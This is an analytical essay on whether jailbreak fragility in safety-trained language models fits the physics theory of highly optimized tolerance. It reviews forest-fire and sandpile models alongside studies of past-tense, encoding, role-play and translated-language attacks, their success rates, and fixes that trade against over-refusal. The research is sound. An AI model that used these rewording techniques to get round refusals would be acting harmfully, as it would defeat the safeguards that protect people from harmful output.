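# Whether safety-trained language models show highly optimized tolerance fragility

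## Two explanations of why robust systems sometimes fail badly

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle proposed highly optimized tolerance (HOT) in the late 1990s to explain why robust systems such as power grids, computer networks and living organisms can fail badly. They argued that optimizing a system against expected shocks makes it robust to those shocks but fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in its own design. An older theory, self-organized criticality (SOC), explains rare and very large failures without appealing to design. It holds that some systems drive themselves to a critical point, where a small trigger can cause an event of any size.

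Some language models refuse most harmful requests but answer one when somebody rewords it. They resemble the systems that Carlson and Doyle described, though perhaps only superficially. Training may instead have missed some inputs, so that the model behaves on them much as it would have without that training. This simpler explanation, called incomplete generalization, requires no theory from physics. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know something about how developers teach a model to refuse and what the physicists' models contain.

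### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style. Its training text includes dangerous material, so it may well continue a harmful request with harmful text.

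Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. They usually start with supervised examples, which are sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. People write these, or other models generate them from written guidelines. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which may give a reason or suggest something safer. Training shifts the weights so that answers like these become more probable.

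Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, and human raters, or a second model that imitates their judgments, score them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so developers mark down over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well as harmful answers. The same method can teach a model that operates software to avoid harmful actions. Training methods vary between developers, and "safety training" is the common name for the parts that deal with harm.

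No training set contains every harmful request. Developers work from the ones they have seen or can imagine, and the range and frequency of those requests make up the anticipated distribution. A novel perturbation is a change that developers did not anticipate in training. It can affect the input, the model's setting, or the model itself, as when somebody alters the weights after training.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to withhold. Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. An attack with an independent 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so the same model can look nearly secure or badly exposed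 depending on how many attempts are allowed. The rate also depends on which requests the testers choose and on which person or program judges whether an answer is harmful.

### The forest model

In their December 1998 preprint *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle explained their theory with a toy forest. The forest is a 32 by 32 grid, and each of its 1,024 sites either holds a tree or is empty. A spark then falls on one site. If the site is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to any trees directabove, below, left and right of it, and then to their neighbors. The fire can't cross empty sites, so it burns the whole connected cluster of trees and nothing else.

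The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after the spark. Carlson and Doyle defined the yield as

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

where ρ is the density, the share of sites that hold trees before the spark, and ⟨f⟩ is the expected loss, the share of the grid that burns on average. Planting more trees raises the first term. It also connects the trees to one another, and past a certain point that raises the second term faster.

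When trees are planted at random at low density, they form small, separate clusters, and a fire destroys almost nothing. At a critical density, about 0.59 on a large grid of this kind, a giant cluster appears that stretches from one side of the forest to the other. Above that density the yield falls. For a very large grid the formula becomes Y = ρ − P∞², where P∞ is the probability that a given site belongs to the giant cluster. The term is squared because the spark hits the giant cluster with probability P∞ and then burns a share P∞ of the grid. At a density of 0.9 nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, so the expected loss is about 0.81 and the yield is about 0.09.

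A planter who knows where sparks tend to fall can do far better. Knowing the exact site of the next spark would make the problem trivial, since leaving that one site empty prevents any fire. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best layout would be a regular pattern of equal cells. Carlson and Doyle studied a case in between, with sparks most likely in the upper left corner and less and less likely away from it, following the tail of a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution). They optimized the forest in two ways:

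- In the first they filled the grid completely except for straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks, and searched for the best number and position of these cuts.
- In the second they began with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield.

The second method produced firebreaks even though it contains no instruction to build them. The trees ended up in compact stands surrounded by closed barriers of empty sites. Yields rose above 0.9 at densities where random planting would lose nearly everything, and the procedure examined only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. The letter that followed, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), reports that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states in this kind of model. This matters for applying the theory elsewhere, because real engineering rarely finds a true optimum.

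Both methods put most of the firebreaks where sparks are likely. Each firebreak leaves less room for trees, so it is worthwhile only where it prevents enough expected damage. The corner where sparks are common is therefore divided into many small stands, while the regions where sparks are rare keep a few large ones. Most fires are small, but occasionally a spark lands in one of the large stands and burns it.

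This balance produces a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so that extreme cases are much more common than under a normal distribution. The probability of a fire of a given size is the sum of the spark probabilities over all stands of that size, and optimization balances the size of a stand against the probability of a spark there. Carlson and Doyle found power-law tails when sparks followed a Gaussian, exponential or Cauchy distribution (the last of which itself has very heavy tails), and over a range of densities. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, later restated the trade-off as a general formula for allocating limited resources to reduce losses.

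The planter accepts an occasional large fire in exchange for more timber. These fires happen with the sparks the planter expected and every firebreak intact, so they are not examples of the fragility that makes the theory interesting.

### What makes a system "robust yet fragile"

Carlson and Doyle list four features of a HOT system:

1. It performs well and is robust to the uncertainties that its designers planned for.
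2. It is hypersensitive to design flaws and to perturbations that nobody anticipated.
3. Its internal structure is specialized, of a kind that random assembly would almost never produce.
4. The sizes of its failures follow a power law.

The preprint calls the power law "the least consequential" of the four features, because fire sizes also follow a power law in a randomly planted forest at the critical density. A power law therefore doesn't show whether design shaped a system, but the other three features do.

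The preprint offers two results to explain the hypersensitivity. In the first, a tree grows on a firebreak site that should be empty, so fire crosses the firebreak there and also burns the stand on the other side. A similar change in a random forest does not change the distribution of fire sizes. This result is qualitative, and the preprint does not estimate how much timber is lost because of a typical gap.

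The other result concerns sparks that fall in the wrong places. Carlson and Doyle took a layout that was optimal for Gaussian sparks and exposed it to uniform ones, equally likely at every site. The frequency of fires then increased in proportion to their size, f(c) ∼ c, where c is the number of trees that burn. Normally large fires are the rare ones. Under uniform sparks, however, the chance of hitting a stand is proportional to its area, and the planter had left the large stands undivided precisely because sparks seldom fell there. (The preprint states this result without the derivation, which was unpublished at the time.)

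Under the sparks it was meant for, the designed forest still has much smaller fires on average than a random forest with the same number of trees. In the comparison that Carlson and Doyle plotted, the random forest had the largest average fire even though it had the fewest trees. A planter can also reduce the designed forest's fragility by giving up some yield to guard against gaps in the barriers or several sparks at once. The preprint describes backing off from the peak in this way as a common engineering strategy. In a later paper, *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle made the stronger claim that specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behavior are "inevitably intertwined". The forest example alone shows only that optimizing for one distribution of shocks can create a weakness to another, and that removing the weakness lowers the yield.

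The forest model's creators also say that it doesn't represent any particular system, and they relied on examples to discuss real ones. A computer network can survive the loss of a router or a moderate surge in traffic, but a bug in its software can bring it down. Their most instructive example is water in a pipe, because it compares a designed system with an undesigned one. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes it turns turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water for the same pressure, but it is also extremely sensitive to slight roughness in the wall, vibration and traces of polymer in the water.

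Carlson and Doyle drew a rule of thumb for recognizing HOT from cases like this. A system is probably HOT if small rearrangements, or replacing a specialized part with a more random one, radically change its behavior. The test isn't conclusive, because other kinds of system can also be sensitive to small changes.

### The sandpile

Self-organized criticality does not require a designer. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) introduced it in *Self-Organized Criticality* to explain why things as different as the flow of the Nile and the light of stars fluctuate on all time scales, and why coastlines and mountains look similar at every magnification. Physicists already knew that some materials behave this way at a phase transition, but only when an experimenter tunes the temperature exactly. Since no one tunes a river, Bak and his colleagues proposed that some systems reach this critical point by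 themselves.

Their standard example is a pile of sand, which *Self-organized criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988) describes in more detail. Grains fall on the pile one at a time, at random places. At first the pile is flat and a new grain disturbs very little. As the slope increases, the largest avalanches get bigger, until the slope reaches a critical value and avalanches of every size occur, up to the size of the pile. After that, added sand slides off and the slope stays the same. A pile that starts too steep collapses to the same state. The critical state is called "self-organized" because it is an attractor, meaning that the system approaches it from many different starting points.

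The computer version is a grid in which each cell holds a number representing the local slope. When a cell's number exceeds a fixed threshold, the cell topples, losing four units and giving one to each of its four neighbors. This can push a neighbor over the threshold and make it topple too, which can set off further topplings. Units that pass the edge of the grid leave the system.

Such a grid can't settle with every cell right at its threshold, because the slightest push would then set off a chain reaction across the whole grid. The toppling continues until enough cells lie safely below the threshold to break up the chains, and it stops as soon as a disturbance can no longer travel without limit. This leaves a patchwork of barely stable regions of all sizes. In the 1987 simulations, Bak and his colleagues let grids of 50 by 50 cells settle from a very steep start, disturbed single cells,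 and counted how many others each disturbance reached. Across 200 grids, the frequency of an avalanche of size s fell roughly as 1/s over a roughly hundredfold range of sizes.

Self-organized criticality requires slow driving and fast release. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) reviews sandpile models in which the supply of sand stops during an avalanche and resumes only when the grid is quiet. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026), which applies the theory to writing, describes the same cycle of slow drive, local instability, avalanche and renewed drive. It also warns that a power law is not enough to establish that a system organized itself, and that this requires evidence of a restoring tendency that brings the system back toward the critical point when it drifts away.

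Physicists have applied the theory to earthquakes, solar flares and the firing of nerve cells, with mixed success. *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality*, a 1999 survey, reports that laboratory experiments have not always found criticality even in real sandpiles.

### Where the two explanations differ

Both theories produce power laws, but they differ on why a particular large event happens. According to Marković and Gros, a large event under SOC is a random fluctuation amplified by chance. The grain that starts a huge avalanche is no different from the one before it, which moved nothing. Under HOT, they attribute a large event to a design that keeps frequent losses small but allows large losses from rare perturbations. Someone who knew the layout of a forest and where sparks were expected could predict which stands would make the worst fires.

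The forest experiments make this contrast measurable, but the random forest that Carlson and Doyle used for comparison is a stand-in for SOC, not an example of it. It is critical only because they set its density to the critical value, whereas a sandpile reaches criticality without tuning. Carlson and Doyle (1999) partly closed this gap in *Highly optimized tolerance* by adding design to sandpile models as well as to forests, and reported that it completely changed the character of both.

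An experimenter can move the shocks to such a system to new places or make a small change to its structure. The HOT forest is sensitive to both changes, and its worst fires come when sparks fall where the planter did not expect them or when a barrier has a hole in it. The random critical forest has no barriers, so a small structural change makes no difference, and its fire sizes follow the same distribution wherever the sparks land.

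## What each explanation predicts for a safety-trained model

In the forest model, every spark and tree has a location. Harmful requests don't, so applying highly optimized tolerance to safety training requires a version of the theory that doesn't depend on location. Doyle and Carlson's probability-loss-resource model, published in 2000, is one such version. It treats protection as a fixed resource that a designer divides among possible events.

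### Dividing a fixed budget

The model begins with a list of events. Event i happens with probability pᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ. The designer can spend an amount rᵢ of some resource to make that loss smaller, but the amounts can't add up to more than a total R. The best design minimizes the expected loss

J = Σ pᵢlᵢ, with Σ rᵢ ≤ R

For forest fires, the events are ignitions in different regions, the losses are burned areas and the resource is the density of firebreaks. Doyle and Carlson applied the same formula to websites, where splitting a document into smaller linked files shortens each download, and to data compression, where common symbols get the shortest codes.

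How much a unit of resource helps depends on the system. In forests and websites the loss falls roughly as r^(−β), where β is 2 for forests and 1 for websites. The case β = 1 is the easiest to work through. Leaving out constants, the loss is

lᵢ = 1/rᵢ

so doubling the protection halves the loss. A little extra resource for event i then lowers the expected loss by pᵢ/rᵢ² per unit. At the best design this figure must be the same for every event, because otherwise the designer could gain by moving resource to wherever it does more good. Setting pᵢ/rᵢ² equal to a constant gives

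rᵢ ∝ √pᵢ

An event that is 100 times as common as another therefore gets only ten times the resource. (For other values of β, the square root becomes a power of 1/(1 + β), which for forests is a cube root.)

Suppose a designer has 14 units to divide among three classes of event. Out of every 98 events, 81 are common, 16 are occasional and one is rare. The square roots of 81, 16 and 1 add up to 14, so the optimal amounts are 9 units for common events, 4 for occasional events and 1 for rare events.

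| Class | Share of events | Optimized units | Loss per event, optimized | Loss per event, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 81/98 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| Occasional | 16/98 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| Rare | 1/98 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| Average at the expected frequencies | | | 0.143 | 0.214 |
| Average if all classes are equally frequent | | | 0.454 | 0.214 |

At the expected frequencies, the optimized design's average loss is a third lower than an equal split's. It achieves this by giving the rare class less protection, so each rare event does almost five times as much damage as it would under the equal split. If the three classes become equally frequent, the optimized design's average loss more than triples, to 0.454, while the equal split's stays at 0.214. This increase comes entirely from the change in frequencies, since no protection has failed and each kind of event does as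 much damage as before.

Doyle and Carlson warn that the loss from misjudging the frequencies can approach the size of the largest event, which is 1 in this example. They also mention kinds of disturbance that the designer never considered, such as a new virus or an invasive species. The existing resources may not work at all against these.

The example also shows that some of the fragility can be removed with only a small increase in average loss. Moving one unit from the common class to the rare one raises the average loss at the expected frequencies from 0.143 to 0.149, but if the classes become equally frequent, it lowers the loss from 0.454 to 0.292. A designer with even slight doubts about the frequencies would probably accept that tradeoff.

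### The power law and its critics

A similar calculation gives the sizes of the stands in an optimal forest. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replaced the grid of trees with a continuous area and charged the planter for each unit length of firebreak. If s is the size of a stand and d is the number of dimensions, the firebreak needed per unit of forest is proportional to s^(−1/d), so smaller stands need more of it. The expected damage from a spark is p × s, where p is the local probability of a spark. The yield is highest when

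s ∝ p^(−d/(d+1))

In an ordinary two-dimensional forest the exponent is −2/3, so where sparks are eight times as rare, the stands are four times as large.

This rule produces a power law for the sizes of fires. The probability of a fire of at least a given size falls as that size raised to the power −(1 + 1/d), or −3/2 in two dimensions. The result holds exactly when sparks follow a Gaussian distribution in two dimensions, and with small corrections for other distributions with exponential tails. Simulations by Newman and colleagues on a grid of 128 by 128 sites agreed with it. (They also propose a risk-averse version of the model, which gives up a little yield to make the largest fires much rarer.)

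Newman and colleagues point out that the measured exponent for real forest fires is about −1/2, not −3/2. With an exponent of −1/2, fires at least 100 times as large are only ten times as rare, whereas with −3/2 they would be 1,000 times as rare.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, traced the discrepancy to the continuum calculation's assumption that stand size varies smoothly from place to place, which is reasonable only where firebreaks are densely packed. Where firebreaks are sparse, neighboring stands can differ greatly in size, and the exponent becomes −1/d, or −1/2 in two dimensions, which agrees with the wildfire data. They also analyzed a one-dimensional model with a limited number of cuts and found both slopes, −2 among small events and −1 among large ones.

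This reply keeps the theory consistent with the data, but it makes the slope less useful as evidence, since HOT is now compatible with more than one slope. Doyle and Carlson had also noted that recent fires seem to have much the same exponent as historical fires, which burned when nobody was building firebreaks. They suggested that natural barriers might limit fires in a similar way, and called their conclusions about forests speculative.

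Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, object that the derivation obtains a power law for failures by assuming three other power laws. The first relates the cost of a failure to its size, the second relates the cost of protection to the size of failure it permits, and the third describes how many sites have a given probability of failing. They then show that the derivation needs only the first two, because any distribution that still includes some sites as the probability of failing approaches zero leads to a power law.

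We have no particular reason to expect either cost relation to hold for a language model, so failing to find a power law there would be weak evidence of whether training had made the model fragile. The misallocation in the worked example, however, arises whenever extra protection has diminishing returns, because the best design then gives more protection to the common class than to the rare one, whatever the exact formula.

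### Applying the model to safety training

In a language model, the sparks are harmful inputs, and the anticipated distribution is the probabilities assumed for them. The firebreaks are trained protection, meaning the model's learned tendency to refuse a certain kind of request or answer it safely. The loss is the harm when that protection fails.

The limited resource is partly data. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) observes that pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety training data, which leaves many of a model's abilities not covered by safety examples. Developers can now use other models to write examples cheaply, so data may be the easier limit to relax.

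Over-refusal is probably the harder one. Just as a firebreak occupies land that could have held trees, a tendency to refuse blocks some harmless requests. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in April 2023, is an example. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that its developers trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Under the most successful publicly shared role-play attack in their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 75% of requests and Claude gave none. But Claude also refused a harmless request that they presented in the same way.

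Training can impose a third limit, on how far the model may change. Wei and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose training objective penalized departures from the base model. Such a penalty preserves the model's general abilities, but developers must then weigh any added protection against the change it requires in the model.

The most serious weakness of the analogy is that attackers choose their inputs. Sparks in the forest fall according to a fixed distribution, but somebody who wants a harmful answer can try one approach after another and may share a successful one with thousands of others. In the worked example, an attacker who always chose the rare class would cause a loss of 1 per event against the optimized design and 0.214 against the equal split. The equal split is the best possible defense against an attacker who can choose any class, since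 any other division leaves some class with less protection. Developers who expect determined attackers therefore have a reason not to optimize for average frequencies. The theory can accommodate some of this, because Doyle and Carlson extended their model to cases in which the allocation of resources changes the probabilities of events, though they had websites in mind rather than an adversary.

Learned protection can also spread beyond its examples. In the resource model, classes are connected only by the shared budget, so a unit allocated to one class does not protect any other. A language model uses the same weights for every request, so training it to refuse one kind may make it more or less careful with related kinds. If protection usually spreads, a narrow set of examples could produce broad safety, and the misallocation would matter little. If training on one kind of request weakens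 protection against another, a language model could be more fragile than the resource model implies.

The size of a failure is also hard to define. Burned trees in a stand can be counted, but researchers have no agreed unit for the harm a language model's answer does. Wei and colleagues classified an answer as a failure if it addressed the harmful request, and did not grade its accuracy or quality. This classification can show how often protection fails, but not whether severity follows a power law or whether the rarest failures are also the worst.

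### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues also gave one of the clearest early statements of incomplete generalization, which they call "mismatched generalization", as an explanation of jailbreaks. When a request falls outside the safety training examples but within the model's abilities, the model understands and answers it without applying what it learned about safety.

The main illustration is the class of attacks that put a request into an unusual text encoding. A capable model learns to read such encodings during pretraining, but its safety training is unlikely to include examples of them. The experiment used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most successful encoding attack raised these figures to 34% and 38%.

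The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. Its low rate reflects this inability rather than better protection. This supports incomplete generalization, which predicts that a weakness will appear when a model acquires an ability that its safety training doesn't cover, even if the training itself gets no worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

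A second proposed cause of jailbreaks is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some attacks make these aims conflict. Reversing the instructions in one such attack cut its success rate against GPT-4 from 25% to zero, which suggests that the attack had worked because of those instructions. Competing objectives are closer to HOT than mismatched generalization is, because they involve a trade-off. Penalizing a model for refusing harmless instructions makes it more useful but also easier to exploit. But this trade-off is between safety and usefulness, whereas HOT's distinctive claim is that protecting against expected harms weakens protection against unexpected ones.

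Both HOT and incomplete generalization predict the role-play results. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks, which its developers had apparently anticipated, but it was vulnerable to others, and at least one of 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. To choose between the two explanations, one would have to know how Claude would have responded to the other attacks without its role-play training. Wei and colleagues tested finished commercial models and had no access to earlier versions, and they acknowledge that they confirmed their own two hypotheses only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes they proposed as a prominent hypothesis, and the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

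### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table below compares HOT with self-organized criticality (SOC) and incomplete generalization on six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | HOT | SOC | Incomplete generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against unanticipated inputs, compared with the same model without safety training | Lower | Unrelated to what the training covered | About the same |
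| Effect of more training against expected inputs | Protection elsewhere falls further | The system returns to the same critical state | Protection elsewhere stays the same or improves |
| Small changes to the model itself | Large loss of safety, especially in heavily optimized models | The pattern of failures stays the same | No special sensitivity |
| Protection across different kinds of input | Uneven, and strongest where developers expected most harm | Roughly even | Strongest near the training examples |
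| Attacks carried from one model to another | Work best between models with similar training | No reason for the same input to work twice | Work where both models have the same ability and the same gap |
| Severity of failures | Power law, with the worst failures in neglected areas | Power law, with nothing unusual about the triggers of the worst failures | No particular distribution |

Uneven protection counts against SOC but hardly separates HOT from incomplete generalization. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), a study of forests with many self-interested planters, describes the landscape of a self-organized forest as homogeneous, unlike that of a HOT forest. But gaps in a set of training examples would also produce uneven protection. The transfer of attacks between models hardly separates HOT from incomplete generalization either, because models with similar training are likely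 to share gaps. Severity can at best distinguish incomplete generalization from SOC and HOT, and only after researchers agree on how to measure it.

Sensitivity to small weight changes is more informative, since incomplete generalization is mainly about inputs and doesn't explain why slightly altered weights should make a model unsafe. Even so, a fragile model isn't necessarily a HOT system, because a large enough disturbance damages everything a model has learned. Fragility supports HOT only if safety deteriorates faster than the model's other abilities and heavier optimization makes the deterioration worse.

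The explanations differ mainly on whether optimizing a model for expected cases lowers its protection elsewhere or merely fails to raise it. Suppose a model without safety training answers 60% of harmful requests in some unfamiliar form. If it still answers 60% after training against familiar forms, the training has not improved protection against the unfamiliar one, as incomplete generalization predicts. If it now answers 75%, the training has made the model more vulnerable to the unfamiliar form, and HOT becomes a serious explanation. If it answers 40%, the training has improved protection against the unfamiliar form too, though not completely.

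In the worked example, optimization left the rare class worse off than an equal split of resources would have, but better off than if it had received none. So in the basic resource model, protecting one class never makes another less safe than it was in an undefended system. A supporter of HOT could still make the weaker claim that a narrowly trained model is less safe against unfamiliar requests than one whose developers spread the same effort more widely. That is very likely true, but incomplete generalization also implies it.

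Protection can fall below its starting point only if the system begins with some general defense that optimization uses up. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes such a case in a model of the ageing immune system. A young immune system has many naive cells, which can respond to infections the body has not met before. With each exposure, memory cells specialized for past infections replace some of them. The body becomes better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones. In the model, this happens through overspecialization, without any accumulation of defects. The equivalent in a language model would be a general caution that later, more specific safety training reduced. Comparing the same language model before and after a round of targeted training would show whether this had happened.

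The choice of starting point also matters because a base model often fails to follow instructions, so it may give few usable answers to harmful requests even though nobody has taught it to refuse. Instruction training makes it more helpful with both harmless and harmful requests. A finished model could therefore look more dangerous than its base model on some inputs even if safety training did no damage. A fairer comparison is with a model that received the same instruction training but no safety training. If no such model is available, the next best option is an experiment that changes only the amount or variety of safety training.

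### Whether anyone has tested the theory by name

In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested the working hypothesis that the networks controlling cell division are HOT systems. They applied Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, which uses random sampling to find the parts of a system that most affect its behavior, to three mathematical models of these networks. They used the results to sort robust mechanisms from fragile ones, and reported that fragile mechanisms are among the targets in clinical cancer trials.

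Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on the safety training of language models. The closest work examines fragility but was not designed to test HOT. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), for example, studies how safety-trained models are affected by quantization (storing the weights with less precision) and by random noise added to their weights or internal activity. It finds that standard safety training can leave a model fragile to such changes, and proposes a further stage of training to make it more robust. If that stage doesn't reduce ordinary performance or protection against expected requests, the fragility was an avoidable flaw rather than a necessary result of optimization.

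The evidence on HOT therefore has to come from experiments designed for other purposes. The most useful ones measure protection against both familiar and unfamiliar requests, and include a version of the model with less safety training or none.

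## Refusing harmful requests in familiar and unfamiliar wording

The simplest way to test a model outside the anticipated distribution is to reword a harmful request without changing its meaning. HOT and incomplete generalization both predict that the model will refuse less reliably when the wording is unfamiliar. HOT also assumes that protection is local, so training against one form of a request should leave the model no safer, or even less safe, against other forms.

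### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that rewording a harmful request as a question about the past can get a model to answer it. They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword them this way. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request on each target model and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, attack success against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. The success rate with a single rewording was 57%, so repeated attempts account for only part of the increase.

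Seven other models had the same weakness to varying degrees. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% to Llama-3 8B, which ran with extra safety instructions. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. For GPT-4o, it was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 73% with a simple rule-based check.

For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last three topics contain more telltale words, which alone can often trigger a refusal. Questions about the future were less effective than questions about the past, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and only 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

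One comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o looks very much like HOT, because the newer model, GPT-4o, was much better protected against a well-known attack but worse protected against a new one. The older attack, which adds computer-optimized text to a request, succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4o. Under the same judge, the new past-tense attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. But the two models differ in ability and in much of their training, so the comparison can't show that protection against the old attack caused the weakness to the new one.

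The same problem affects R2D2, a model whose developers trained it specifically against that older kind of attack. Its past-tense rate was 98%, the highest of any model tested, but it also answered 23% of direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test a version without the special training.

To test a fix, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They filled the rest of the training set with ordinary conversations, in varying proportions. They also counted how often the model refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

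| Refusals as a share of the training set | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The smallest dose removed about two-thirds of the weakness and added three points of over-refusal. The model also learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not among its training examples, which suggests that it had lacked examples of the form and not the capacity to handle it. Under HOT, shifting protection toward the past tense should have weakened it somewhere else. Direct requests still failed at least 98% of the time, and the cost appeared as over-refusal instead. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not check whether the repair had weakened the model against other unusual forms.)

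The gap remained a year later. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 60 harmful requests set in West Africa. They wrote each request in English and Hausa and in several time frames. The models responded safely to 40.0% of requests in the present tense, 15.6% in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. All three did worst on past-tense requests.

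These figures don't mean that safety deteriorated after 2024, because the requests were different. Some concerned lesser harms such as exam cheating, and the models answered most of the requests even when asked directly. Tense still had a large effect within the experiment.

The future-tense result does not fit HOT easily. Developers presumably anticipate direct requests in the present tense most, yet the models were safer when the question was about the future. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested two possible reasons for the difference between past and future: training sets may contain many harmful requests phrased as hypotheticals, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent than speculation. Only the first reason fits a design that allocates protection by how often each kind of request is expected.

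### Languages absent from training

Models can refuse harmful requests much more reliably after translation than after a change of tense, even though translation changes every word. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a training set in 44 languages that pairs harmful requests with refusals and similar harmless requests with helpful answers. They fine-tuned three open, instruction-trained models on it, first with supervised examples and then with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They then tested the models on 200 separate harmful requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from the training set.

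The table gives attack success on the translated requests, leaving out English.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Untrained languages, before | Untrained languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

After training, attack success in the untrained languages was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the trained ones. Training on related languages probably helped in some cases, since Bosnian, for example, is very close to Croatian. But Basque and Georgian have no close relatives in the training set, and attack success against Apertus still ended at 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian. In Zulu, however, attack success against the same model fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

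Attack success rose after training in only one of the 177 combinations of three models and 59 languages. For Olmo in Amharic, it went from 5.8% to 23.1%. Amharic was one of the trained languages, whereas HOT predicts losses in neglected areas. The initial rate may have been low because the original Olmo wrote too little usable Amharic to give harmful answers.

Transfer from English alone is much less reliable. Before any of this training, a larger Olmo model answered none of the harmful requests in the original English but 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, answering 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. Among commercial models, Said and Sani found that GPT-5.1 was safer in English than in Hausa, while Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa. The even protection that Neuwinger and colleagues achieved may therefore depend on having examples in dozens of languages.

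### Why languages and tenses might differ

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already proposed an explanation for this difference. A language model converts each input into lists of numbers, called internal representations, and works with those. They cite evidence that models trained mostly on English represent a concept similarly whatever language it appears in, so a refusal learned in one language can apply in another. They suggest that past and present tense need distinct representations because the model has to track when something happens. A refusal learned in one tense could therefore fail to apply in the other.

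This remains a hypothesis, since neither they nor Neuwinger and colleagues compared the representations directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that refusal spreads by similarity. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of harmful training requests and kept the harmless remainder. A Llama-3 model without safety training refused about 4% of these remainders. After refusal training, in which refusals carried a fifth of the weight and ordinary answers the rest, it refused 71%. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the remainders to be less and less like the originals, the refusal rate dropped to 45%. In a related test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had internal representations closer to those of the remainders than the harmless requests it answered did.

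In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) compared successful and failed past-tense attacks on four open models and identified a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that appeared only in the successful attacks. Switching these heads off lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, while switching off random heads lowered it by one or two. This fits the idea that models handle tense separately, but it leaves most of the failure unexplained, because the attack originally succeeded 28% to 51% of the time.

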